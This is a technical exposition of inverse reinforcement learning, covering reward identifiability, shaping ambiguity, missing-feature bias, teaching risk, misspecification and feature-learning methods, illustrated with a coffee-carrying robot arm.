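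Skalse and colleagues worked out how precisely unlimited data would determine the reward under each assumption about the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is optimal, the data determine the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions best in every state. If the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy model with a known β, the data determine it up to shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible results that keep the action's average reward fixed. For example, if the cup slips on one swing in ten, a reward of −10 for a slip and 0 otherwise has the same average as a reward of −1 either way. Recorded trips also do not determine the reward in any state the person cannot reach.

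Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for the compatible rewards. Rearranging the causal model's backward pass, with discounting added, gives

R(s, a) = log P(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The demonstrations supply P but not V. Cao and colleagues proved that any function V determines exactly one reward, and that this reward reproduces the observed policy. Setting V to zero gives the log-probability reward that Rawat and Rust used as their extreme case.

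Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so they provide only n(k − 1) independent constraints and leave n degrees of freedom. The fork example has two states with two actions each, so there are four rewards to find, and the owner's action frequencies provide two constraints. One of the two remaining degrees of freedom raises or lowers the rewards of both options at the start by the same amount, and the other is the potential of the fork.

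Cao and colleagues also ran a numerical test with 10 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They gave an optimiser the exact policy, which ruled out sampling error, and started it from six random points. The fitted reward reproduced the policy to within a few ten-thousandths but was clearly different from the true reward.

All these results assume that the model correctly describes how the data were generated, but Skalse and colleagues warn that people are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

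### Watching the same person in different conditions

Telling the compatible rewards apart requires demonstrations from conditions where they predict different behaviour, such as a different discount factor. Suppose a second person shares the owner's reward but counts each move half as much as the one before. This person would take path A on about 6 per cent of trips under the original reward in the table and about 45 per cent under the shaped reward, so a few dozen trips would be enough to tell which reward is right.

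Cao and colleagues proved the general result that an observer can determine a reward up to a constant from its policies under two discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics. When they added a second policy with a discount factor of 0.25 to their numerical test, the optimiser recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large as before.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the precise meaning of "sufficiently different" in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same wrong reward. Even when identification is possible, the recovered reward can be inaccurate in practice. Cao and colleagues note that the reward comes from solving a system of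 linear equations, and if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

One environment can be enough if trajectories have a fixed length and can end in many places. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues studied this case for deterministic worlds with a single starting state. The maximum entropy formula then gives the total reward of every trajectory up to a shared constant, as log P(τ) + log Z. Splitting these totals into rewards for single moves requires enough different trajectories. The fork example has three totals and four moves, so the totals do not determine the reward of each move.

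Kim, Shiragur and colleagues proved that, where every state and action can be reached from every other, a long enough trip determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the lengths of the possible loops have no common divisor above 1. Standing still is a loop of length 1, so allowing it is enough. They advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values to build a maze in which the mouse can stay put. This works because, if trips can end anywhere, the shaping term γᵀψ(s_T) differs between them and changes their frequencies, unless ψ is the same everywhere. This doesn't help with the coffee cup, since every trip ends at the cup's destination.

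Their result covers only deterministic worlds. Cao and colleagues extended the theorem to worlds with random outcomes, where the actions must also differ enough in their effects. For example, if every action leads to every state with equal probability, we can't tell from the person's choices which states they like.

Another option is to ask the owner to compare behaviours. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between short pieces of behaviour, with Boltzmann noise, would determine the reward of every possible move. Some of the questions would be odd, such as whether the owner prefers a single swing of the arm to nothing at all. Comparisons between complete trips from the start, like demonstrations, can't rule out shaped versions of the reward. They conclude that most sources of data are ambiguous in similar ways within one environment, so adding environments is a more promising way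 to reduce the ambiguity.

### When the ambiguity does harm

All the rewards compatible with a Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy demonstrator have the same best actions in the environment where the robot learned, so the ambiguity doesn't change the movements the robot plans there.

The two rewards can lead to different behavior when an action starts to have different results. Suppose the robot had to stop at the fork only because of a vase, which somebody then removes. The command that used to bring the cup to the fork now takes it straight to the destination, still away from the laptop. If the robot has attached its rewards to commands, the original reward scores this command at −1.25 and path A at −4.45, so the robot avoids the laptop. The shaped reward scores the command at −6.25, without the +3.75 that used to compensate for reaching the fork, so the robot carries the coffee over the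 keyboard.

This is consistent with the guarantee of Ng and colleagues, which holds for any dynamics. Their formula computes the added reward from the state the arm reaches, and in the new scene it would add nothing to the direct move. But a robot that learned a single number for each command has no record of which part of that number was shaping.

Rewards that depend on the next state can agree on the old data but differ once an action's results change. If a gripper slips on 10% of swings, a reward of −10 for each slip and a reward of −1 for each swing both average −1 per swing. A better gripper that halves the chance of a slip raises the first average to −0.5 and leaves the second unchanged. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for every action whose results have changed, whatever average we choose, some reward compatible with the old data produces it. The theorem requires a reward that can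 vary with the next state. A reward on states and actions alone avoids this problem, but in a deterministic world it still permits every kind of shaping, as the removed vase shows.

Economists face the same problem when they predict the effect of a new policy. Rawat and Rust describe Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate had varied little, so past behaviour could not show how people would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues estimated the preferences of car owners and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens, raise revenue and cut emissions. To make such a forecast, economists have to recover the preferences themselves, because a reward that only fits behaviour under the old tax could give wrong predictions under a new one.

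### A few features or a value for every state

A linear reward on a small set of features leaves much less room. In a deterministic task, the maximum entropy model implies

log P(τ) − log P(τ′) = θ · (Φ(τ) − Φ(τ′))

Each pair of paths with different feature counts gives one equation for the weights, and the three paths give enough equations to determine both weights. The shaped reward is no longer a candidate, because it scores the move to the fork at −6.25 and the move along B at +3.75. Both moves have a length of 1 and no exposure, so any pair of weights must score them equally. The paths still don't determine the weight of any feature, or combination of features, whose count is the same on every path.

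Restricting the reward to states also helps, even without a list of features. When the reward does not depend on the action, it cancels from the comparison between two actions in the same state, so the robot can infer from the frequencies how much better it is to be in one next state than in another. Cao and colleagues proved that in a deterministic world, the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when chains of such comparisons link all the states. However, there may be no state-only reward that fits the demonstrations. B and C both lead from the fork to the destination, so with only these states, a state-only reward would predict equal use of the two, but the owner took B on seven trips and C on two. The robot would need states along the way to tell the paths apart.

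A neural network that can assign every state and action its own reward brings the ambiguity back. Abbeel and Ng's grid had 16,384 cells and 64 features, so a linear reward there has 64 unknown weights. By the count above, a fully flexible reward on cells and actions would leave 16,384 numbers undetermined even if the robot knew the expert's policy exactly. The reward that training returns then depends on the network's starting weights, its architecture and any penalty on complicated functions. The robot-arm experiments test how much this hurts the performance of trained networks.

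Cao and colleagues write that replacing states with features "does not significantly change the problem considered". That is right if the reward can be any function of the features. Features narrow the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations when the reward has a fixed formula with few weights, so a large network on top of hand-picked features would lose much of this benefit.

Real demonstrations are also limited in number and leave many states unvisited. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) used 20 trips by two kinds of simulated traveller to infer which tiles were forbidden on a 6-by-6 grid where water was off limits. Their method found the water, but it also marked some ordinary tiles as forbidden because no traveller had crossed them. A feature that identifies water would distinguish the two. However, a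 small feature set can give a unique answer even when it lacks something the owner cares about.

### Returning every compatible reward

Some researchers compute the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward consistent with the demonstrations, instead of picking one. Earlier work on these sets generally assumed at least one optimal demonstrator. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They need only an upper bound, ε, on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible, and they keep the rewards under which every demonstrator's shortfall is within that demonstrator's bound. They also fix the scale of the rewards, because shrinking a reward would otherwise shrink the shortfall and make the bound meaningless.

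An inferior demonstrator can be informative in this scheme. Suppose the owner is optimal and always takes B, which gives the wedge of weights described earlier. A housemate always takes C, and the robot knows that C scores at most 1.5 points below the best path. C is one unit longer than B, so the length weight cannot be below −1.5, which rules out some of the weights that the owner's choices allowed.

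Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of remaining rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues also prove two bounds on how badly the truly optimal behaviour can score under any reward in the set. The first is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal. The second does not require a near-optimal demonstrator, but the demonstrators must vary enough that every seriously wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's bound. The researchers also construct data on which the first bound is arbitrarily small but the reward fitted by maximum entropy IRL still has a fixed error. Maximum entropy IRL tends to give high reward to whatever people do often, including their shared mistakes.

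The set of rewards that fit the demonstrations always includes a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal. A robot therefore still needs a way to choose among them before it acts. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues pick the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor baseline policy.

They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. In the harder version, each simulated demonstrator knew of only one portal. The score measured how far truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible return under the learned reward, so lower is better. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the score fell from 0.389 to 0.043 for the feasible-set method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 for maximum entropy IRL. A constant reward would score zero because it makes all behaviour equally good. A low score therefore shows that the learned reward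 permits the right behaviour, but does not guarantee that a planner would choose it.

A second test avoids that problem. Five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned to score answers from their examples. The learned score ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one in 70 per cent of cases on average, against 32 per cent for maximum entropy IRL and 50 per cent for a constant reward. Both tests suit the new method, because the demonstrators' errors were systematic and maximum entropy IRL treats errors as random.

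The method's weak point is ε. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking performance. A bound that is too tight excludes the true reward. If the robot assumed that the housemate's detour lowered the reward by at most 1 point, it would rule out every length weight below −1, including the −1.25 it inferred from the owner's ten trips.

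## What the theory predicts when a feature is missing

So far, the robot has had every feature the owner cares about. If one is missing, maximum entropy IRL still returns a reward function, and its model still matches the demonstrated averages of the known features. To match them, it has to attribute the missing feature's influence to the known features that vary with it.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines IRL with incomplete features as the task of finding both the features and the reward function that best explain the demonstrations. A robot would attempt this only if it had some indication that its feature list was incomplete. The calculations below assume a robot that treats its list as complete and fits weights only for the features on it.

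### The three paths without the laptop feature

Suppose the arm has no way to detect the laptop. The owner makes the same ten trips, but the robot records only their lengths (1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C), which average 2.1. A length weight of zero would give an average of 2, so the weight has to be slightly positive. The fitted value solves

(e^θ + 2e^(2θ) + 3e^(3θ)) / (e^θ + e^(2θ) + e^(3θ)) = 2.1

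which gives θ ≈ +0.15. The table compares this fit with the earlier one and with uniform guessing.

| | Both features | Length only | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length weight | −1.25 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Exposure weight | −3.20 | none | none |
| P(A), P(B), P(C) | 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.28, 0.33, 0.38 | 0.33 each |
| Average length | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Average exposure | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
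| Log-likelihood per demonstration | −0.802 | −1.091 | −1.099 |

The owner dislikes long paths, but the learned weight mildly rewards them. A robot that plans with this weight takes C every time. While the laptop is there, C is 1.25 points worse for the owner per trip than B. If somebody takes the laptop away, the owner's best path is A, but the robot still takes C, which is 2.5 points worse than A. The robot would take a longer path if one became available, because every extra unit of length adds to the learned reward.

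A robot that reproduces the fitted distribution does badly in a different way. Its average length equals the owner's, but it carries the cup over the laptop on 28 per cent of trips instead of 10. At 3.20 points per unit of exposure, the extra exposure loses 0.59 points a trip. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it applies only if the robot matches every feature in the owner's reward.

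The length-only model also predicts the owner's choices barely better than uniform guessing. Some methods treat a fit this poor as a sign that a feature is missing.

### The direction and size of the error

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let Φ be the counts of the known features and Ψ the count of the missing one, with true weights θ* and η. The owner's trips follow P(τ) ∝ exp(θ* · Φ(τ) + ηΨ(τ)). The robot fits weights θ̂ to the known features alone, and the fit stops when the two averages agree:

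average Φ under (θ̂, 0) = average Φ under (θ*, η)

Compare both sides with a model that has the true weights on the known features and ignores the missing one, (θ*, 0). The derivative of an average feature count with respect to a weight is a covariance. For small changes, moving the known weights from θ* to θ̂ therefore shifts the average of Φ by Cov(Φ)(θ̂ − θ*), and bringing in the missing feature shifts it by Cov(Φ, Ψ)η. The two shifts must be equal, so

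θ̂ − θ* ≈ Cov(Φ)⁻¹ Cov(Φ, Ψ) η

The error in the known weights is the inverse covariance of the known features, times their covariance with the missing feature, times the missing weight. The product of the first two factors gives the coefficients of a least-squares prediction of the missing count from the known counts. The better a known feature predicts the missing one, with the other features held fixed, the more of the missing weight it absorbs.

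The direction of the error depends on where the laptop is as well as on the owner's preferences. In the coffee task, the only path that exposes the laptop is the shortest, so length and exposure have a negative covariance. The exposure weight is also negative, so their product gives a positive error in the length weight, and the robot underestimates how much the owner dislikes long paths. If the laptop were beside the longest path instead, the covariance would be positive and the robot would overestimate that dislike.

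The formula is accurate when the missing weight is small. For an owner with an exposure weight of −0.3, it predicts an error of 0.21 in the length weight, which matches the error found by solving the fit exactly. For the real weight of −3.20, it predicts an error of 2.26, while the actual error is 1.40. The predicted sign is correct, but the size is too large because the covariances change a lot as the exposure weight grows. The formula becomes exact for a missing weight of any size if we average each covariance over all the models on the straight line between the fitted weights and the true ones, which gives 1.40 in the example. Computing these averages requires knowing the true weights, so the exact version is useful mainly for understanding the error.

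### Omitted variables in econometrics

Economists call the same problem omitted-variable bias. Suppose a researcher regresses wages on years of schooling and leaves out ability. If more able people stay in school longer, the coefficient on schooling includes part of the effect of ability. In a linear regression, the expected error in the coefficients is Cov(X)⁻¹ Cov(X, z)γ, where X is the set of included variables, z is the omitted variable and γ is its coefficient. This is the formula above, but in linear regression it is exact however large γ is.

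Another difference is that the covariances in the wage regression describe the people in the sample, while those in maximum entropy IRL describe the paths available in the model. Adding or removing a path can therefore change the error even if the owner's trips stay the same.

In a linear regression, omitting a variable that is uncorrelated with the included ones does not bias their coefficients. In maximum entropy IRL, zero covariance removes the error only to first order, while full independence removes it entirely. Suppose each of the three path lengths came in two versions, one over the laptop and one clear of it. The probability of a path would then be a length term times an exposure term, and the length-only fit would recover the weight of −1.25 exactly. The robot would still be dangerous, because it could not tell the two versions apart and would pass over the laptop on half of its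 trips, compared with about 4 per cent for the owner. A missing feature can therefore make the robot behave badly without distorting any of the weights it has.

Economists who model choices routinely accept that they can't observe everything a person considers. Rawat and Rust explain that optimal choices can look random in these models because the person sees more of the state than the researcher does. If the unseen part adds an independent random shock of a particular kind to each option's reward, the choices follow the same exponential formula as in maximum entropy IRL. The unseen laptop isn't such a shock, because it lowers the reward of the same path on every trip, and that path is also the shortest.

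*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how much information missing observations may have carried, without identifying or reconstructing them. The method gives each trajectory a hidden factor that represents everything relevant that the record leaves out. In the coffee table example, this factor might represent whether the laptop was open that day. A low estimate supports more confidence in later uses of the data.

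Missing information can also cause errors when the reward is complete. In a driving example from *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward depends only on the distance to the car in front, which the learner can measure. The driver can also see how hard that car is braking, but the learner can't. The braking affects both what the driver does and how the distance changes, so the recorded data mislead the learner about what each action achieves. The learned policy can then perform worse than the driver. Adding a feature to the reward would not solve this, because the reward does not depend on the braking.

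### More data and more flexible rewards

Collecting more than ten trips would reduce the variance of the estimate but not its bias. With more trips along the same three paths, in the same proportions, the average length would still be 2.1 and the fitted weight would stay at +0.15. Its standard error would fall from about 0.26 with ten trips to 0.026 with a thousand. After a thousand trips, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.10 to 0.20, far from the owner's −1.25.

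A larger sample can make the robot more likely to get the sign of the length weight wrong. The weight should be negative, but the fitted weight is negative only if, by luck, A appears more often than C in the sample. If each trip is an independent draw with probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for A, B and C, this happens in about 18 per cent of samples of ten trips and about 3 per cent of samples of 100. With a thousand trips it almost never happens.

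More varied demonstrations change the fitted weight but don't solve the problem. Suppose the laptop is absent on half the trips, and on those trips the owner takes A 73 per cent of the time. The average length over all trips falls to 1.71, and the fitted length weight becomes −0.44. The sign is now correct, so the robot takes the shortest path everywhere, including over the laptop when it is there. No single length weight gives the right path in both situations, and the robot has no feature to distinguish them.

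We could also let the reward be any function of length, not just a multiple of length. The best such function gives the highest reward to a length of 2 and fits the ten trips perfectly, with a log-likelihood of −0.802. The robot then takes B, as the owner usually does. When the laptop is gone it still takes B, because it has learned that the owner likes paths of medium length. The perfect fit also removes the only sign that a feature was missing. Bobu and colleagues point out that a finite set of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, whether it combines them with a weighted sum or a neural network. For example, if a new path of length 2 ran over the laptop, no function of length could distinguish it from B.

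### Teaching risk

If more demonstrations do not help, the owner has to give the robot another feature, and may have to choose which one to teach first. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, proposed a measure for this choice. They assume that the true reward is linear in a full list of features, with weights w* scaled to length 1. The learner perceives only Aφ(s), where the matrix A is its *worldview*. For the arm that can't detect the laptop, A keeps length and drops exposure. The *teaching risk* is

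ρ(A; w*) = max w* · v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

Each v is a change in the feature counts that the learner cannot perceive. The risk is the largest change in true reward that such a change of size 1 can cause. It ranges from 0, when no such change affects the true reward, to 1, when the learner can perceive nothing that affects the true reward.

If the worldview simply drops one feature, the teaching risk is the absolute value of that feature's scaled weight. The owner's weights of −1.25 for length and −3.20 for exposure scale to −0.36 and −0.93, so the risk is 0.36 for a robot whose worldview lacks length and 0.93 for one whose worldview lacks exposure.

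The performance bound follows from the definition. If the learner's policy π_L matches the teacher's policy π_T on everything the learner perceives, the remaining difference in feature counts is invisible, and so

|w* · μ(π_T) − w* · μ(π_L)| ≤ ρ ‖μ(π_T) − μ(π_L)‖

If the learner matches what it perceives only to within ε, the gap is less than

ε/σ + ρ · diam

Here diam is the largest distance between the feature counts of any two policies, and σ is the smallest factor by which A stretches a change that the learner can perceive. When the learner perceives every feature undistorted, ρ is 0 and σ is 1, so the bound reduces to Abbeel and Ng's ε.

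The bound can be very loose. In the three-path task with ε = 0, it allows a loss of 7.2 points a trip on the original scale. But a robot that matches the owner's average length can lose at most 1.1 points a trip, by taking A on 45 per cent of trips and C on the other 55. Haug and colleagues also found the bound too pessimistic in their simulations, where learners often performed well even when the risk was fairly high, though performance became less variable as the risk fell.

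Haug and colleagues prove that, when the risk is above zero and a smoothness assumption holds, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. The three-path task is too simple to satisfy the assumption, but it shows the effect. A positive length weight makes C the best path and a negative one makes A the best, so B, the owner's favourite, never ranks first. If the risk is small, however, the truly optimal policy is close to optimal under at least one reward the learner can express.

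A perfect demonstration may not be the safest one to give such a learner. Haug and colleagues give an example with five cells in a row, with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a learner that can recognise only the middle one. The best policy is to go right and then alternate between the last two cells. To the learner, this looks the same as going left and alternating between the two worst cells, so it might learn either. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the learner's only other deterministic option is to alternate between the middle cell and the one to its left. This demonstration earns less reward but prevents the learner from ending up with the worst outcome.

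Demonstrations alone can't lower the teaching risk, so Haug and colleagues let the teacher add features to the learner's worldview. In each round, their algorithm teaches the available feature that reduces the risk most, and the learner then retrains. For the coffee task, it would teach exposure before length. The teacher has to choose from a fixed list, because otherwise it could teach w* · φ as a single feature, which would be telling the learner the reward.

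In tests on small grids, each feature marked one square region. When a grid had a few very good regions and a few obstacles, the algorithm usually taught the feature for one of these first. In 100 larger random grids with 70 teachable features each, learners taught by the algorithm did consistently better than learners whose teacher chose features at random. Another algorithm, which simulated the learner's training with every candidate feature and picked the one with the best result, did slightly better. However, it was much slower and required the teacher to know how the learner learns.

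The rule is harder to apply outside these grids because it depends on the units of the features. In the grids this problem did not arise, since every feature was 1 inside its region and 0 outside. But if we measured length in units ten times as large, the length weight would become −12.5 and the teaching risk of lacking length would rise to 0.97, against 0.25 for exposure. The algorithm would then teach length first, although nothing about the owner or the table has changed. The algorithm also requires the true weights and the learner's worldview. A person teaching a robot may have a good sense of what matters to them but is unlikely to know what the robot already represents.

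### Wrong models of behaviour

A robot can also have every feature but misjudge how the owner's preferences lead to actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which such mistakes are harmless. In their set-up, the demonstrator turns the true reward R* into a policy by a rule g, while the learner assumes a rule f. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if R′ is always equivalent to R*. Equivalent can mean having the same best policies or, more strictly, ranking all policies in the same order.

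| Rule the learner assumes | Mistakes that preserve the full ranking | Mistakes that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | None | None |
| Boltzmann, one fork at a time | A wrong β | Any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong β | A wider class with no simple description |

A wrong β is tolerable because β only rescales the reward. The last column shows an advantage of the Boltzmann model. A planner needs only the best actions, and the model finds them even if the owner's mistakes don't follow the pattern it assumes.

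Under all three rules, even a small mistake in the discount factor or in beliefs about what actions do can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate showed this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), using a distance between rewards that is 0 when they rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. However small the mistake, the distance can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which is typical of unrelated rewards. In 2022 they had presumed that a small mistake would cause only a small error. They also proved that if the assumed rule is continuous, as the Boltzmann and causal entropy rules are, arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy can cause large errors in the reward.

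A tiny mistake can matter a lot. Suppose the gripper slips on 10 per cent of swings but the robot assumes 11 per cent. A reward of 890 for a slip and −110 for a clean swing averages zero at the assumed rate, so the robot could use it to explain an owner who doesn't mind swings. At the real rate, the same reward averages −10 per swing. This effect requires large rewards that almost cancel, and few owners have preferences like that.

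These are worst-case theorems, so a single bad reward is enough to make a rule count as fragile. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate note that some of the counterexamples disappear if the reward cannot depend on an action's result. But fixing the size of the reward is not enough to remove the sensitivity to small changes in the policy, because a large shaping term can hide a small true reward.

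*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) also proves that tiny errors in the assumed model can cause large errors in the reward. In its experiments, however, the error in the reward fell consistently as the assumed model came closer to the demonstrator's actual behaviour, across several biases and environments. Skalse and Abate object that this work measured the numerical distance between rewards, which can be small even when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. The experiments still suggest that improving the model is worthwhile, even though a nearly correct model does not guarantee an accurate reward.

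These theorems don't cover a missing feature. They allow the learner to consider a restricted set of rewards, such as those that are linear in certain features, but the set must contain the true reward, and the length-only robot's set does not. The theorems would not apply even if we treated the laptop as a quirk of behaviour, so that the owner's reward depended only on length and the owner avoided A for some other reason. They also require that some reward in the set can explain the observed policy, and no length-only reward can do so. With length as the only feature, the model makes P(B)² equal to P(A) × P(C) whatever the weight is, but for the owner's trips P(B)² is 0.49 and P(A) × P(C) is 0.02.

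The two errors also need different remedies. Adding a laptop feature would not correct a wrong discount factor, nor would a better model of how the owner makes decisions supply the missing feature. But the two errors can look alike in the data. A length weight of +0.15 gives all three paths nearly equal probabilities, as the Boltzmann model does for someone with a very low β. An owner with a strong preference about the laptop therefore looks to the robot like one who hardly cares which path it takes.

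## Simulation tests of learning features from demonstrations alone

The owner's ten trips show a clear dislike of the path over the laptop, but the robot has no laptop feature to explain it. If the robot could learn the feature from the trips, the owner wouldn't need to do anything more. Researchers first tried this by combining features from a long list, and later by using neural networks and language models. They ran most of the tests in simulation, where they had written the true reward and could check the results against it.

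### Tests with a known reward

In a typical test, researchers choose a reward, compute the best policy for it and let a simulated expert follow that policy, often with some random actions. The method receives the expert's trips but not the reward. Researchers usually score it by the *expected value difference*, the true reward a robot loses by planning with the learned reward instead of the true one. The length-only robot would score 1.25 in the three-path example, because it takes C when the best path is B.

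The researchers then test the learned reward in *transfer* environments, which are new layouts where the same true reward applies, such as a table with the laptop moved. This shows whether the learned reward only records where the expert went.

Simulation tests can show that a method recovers a certain kind of reward from a certain number of demonstrations, but they are weaker evidence that it can recover human preferences. The researchers choose both the reward and the inputs, so the inputs nearly always contain whatever the reward depends on. The simulated expert also tends to make the kind of errors that the method assumes.

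### Combining features from a list

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduced FIRL, a method that searches a large collection of simple features for useful *logical conjunctions*, such as "within 30 centimetres of the laptop, and the laptop is open". FIRL uses quadratic programming to find state rewards that make the demonstrated actions optimal. It then fits a regression tree, which sorts the states into groups with similar rewards through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each group becomes a new feature. According to *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the method also prunes the tree where this hardly worsens the fit.

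FIRL was tested on a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. One expert, the "lawful" driver, drove fast but avoided speeding in the right-hand lane. On a new stretch of road, FIRL's policy chose a different action from the expert's 22.9 per cent of the time, compared with 27.0 per cent for maximum margin planning, 38.6 per cent for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and 42.7 per cent for random driving. The expert's average speed was 2.41 and FIRL's was 2.31, but the two linear methods slowed almost to the minimum of 1.

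Another competing method built new features by training classifiers on existing ones. When Levine and colleagues gave it the speed feature to start from, it matched the expert's average speed exactly. But it sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, so it had not learned the rule that distinguished this driver.

FIRL assumes an optimal expert. In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced this assumption with the maximum entropy model. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions, and here the function maps features to reward. The process needs a rule for how similar the rewards of two states should be. With x for the list of a state's features, the basic rule is

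k(x, x′) = a · exp(−½ Σ λₖ (xₖ − x′ₖ)²)

The number λₖ measures the relevance of feature k, and a sets the overall scale. If the relevance of length is near zero and that of laptop distance is high, two states at the same distance from the laptop get almost the same reward, however long the path. The method fits the rewards and the relevances together by maximising the log-probability of the demonstrations plus a term that favours simple functions.

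The main test was Objectworld, a grid of 32 by 32 cells scattered with coloured objects. A cell has a positive reward if it is within three cells of one colour and two cells of another, a negative reward if it is near only the first colour, and zero reward otherwise. The other colours do not affect the reward. No weighted sum of distances can express this rule, and linear maximum entropy IRL did poorly. The Gaussian process method performed as well as the true reward from 16 demonstrations of eight steps each, including in new layouts. Levine and colleagues chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and they expected linear maximum entropy IRL to do about as well as the Gaussian process method when good features are available.

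They also tested the method on people driving in a highway simulator. It did about as well as with simulated experts, which they took as a sign that the maximum entropy model describes human errors reasonably well. But the people were following a prescribed policy of driving as fast as possible without exceeding twice the speed of traffic near a police vehicle. The experiment therefore tests how people err when they follow a given rule, and gives no information about what drivers want when they aren't given one.

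Choi and Kim returned to logical conjunctions in 2013 with *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which assigns a probability to each possible set of them. Their prior, the *Indian buffet process*, allows any number of features but favours small sets. A sampling algorithm repeatedly proposes changes to the conjunctions and their weights, and tends to keep changes that make the demonstrations more probable.

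On Objectworld, the method found four features where FIRL had found 21, and it predicted about as well as the Gaussian process. It did better than both earlier methods when the simulated expert moved at random on a fifth of its steps. The four features are easy to read, so we can see a mistake in them. Two mention a third colour that has no effect on the true reward. Cells near the first colour but not the second should all have the same reward, but the learned reward was −18.82 for those within nine cells of the third colour and −11.02 for the rest. The difference comes from a spurious correlation, a pattern that held by chance in the training layout.

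All three methods need a list that already contains the right basic features. Choi and Kim assume that an expert supplies every basic feature that might matter, and *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making* (2017) describes their approach as closer to selecting features than to learning them.

### Deep maximum entropy IRL

A neural network can compute its own features from raw inputs, such as a map or a camera image. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to train one with the maximum entropy objective. Let r(s) be the reward the network gives state s, N_E(s) the average number of visits to s in a demonstration, and N(s) the expected number under the current model. The reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards of the states it visits, so the average log-probability of the demonstrations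 is

L = Σ N_E(s) r(s) − log Z

∂L/∂r(s) = N_E(s) − N(s)

The second line says that the reward of a state should rise if the expert visits it more often than the model predicts, and fall if the expert visits it less often. The chain rule then gives the change for the network's weights, θ:

∇L = Σ [N_E(s) − N(s)] ∇r(s)

If the reward is linear, ∇r(s) is φ(s), and the sum is the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones, as before. In a deeper network, *backpropagation* computes ∇r(s) by working backwards from the output, layer by layer.

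A network with one hidden unit shows how it can learn a feature and its weight together. Let the unit compute h(s) = max(0, v · x(s)) from the raw inputs x(s), and let the reward be w · h(s). The gradient for w is the usual difference in feature counts, with h as the feature. The gradient for v is

Σ [N_E(s) − N(s)] · w · x(s), over the states where h(s) is above zero

This second gradient changes what the feature measures, and a feature with a weight of zero does not change at all.

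Suppose each of the three paths has one state of its own and the model starts with equal probabilities. The differences in visits are −0.23 for A, +0.37 for B and −0.13 for C. Training therefore raises the reward for any inputs that distinguish B from the other two paths. These could be distance from the laptop, the curve of the path or the colour of the table beneath it.

Each update runs the network on every state, computes the expected visits with the same backward and forward passes as the linear method, and backpropagates the differences between the demonstrated and expected visits. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on grids because it requires a model of the task and a pass over all its states.

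The tests used Objectworld with simulated experts whose actions were random 30 per cent of the time. The Gaussian process needed fewer demonstrations, but the network reached a similar level of performance as the number of demonstrations grew. The network overfitted slightly more than the Gaussian process as irrelevant colours were added.

Wulfmeier and colleagues designed a second test, Binaryworld, in which every cell is red or blue and the inputs are the colours of the cells in a 3-by-3 neighbourhood. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. The colour of any single cell gives little information about the reward. With 128 demonstrations, the network reconstructed the reward accurately, while the Gaussian process was inaccurate for neighbourhoods it had not encountered. Choi and Kim's conjunctions also did poorly,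 which Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute to the need for a separate conjunction for each of the 512 possible colour patterns.

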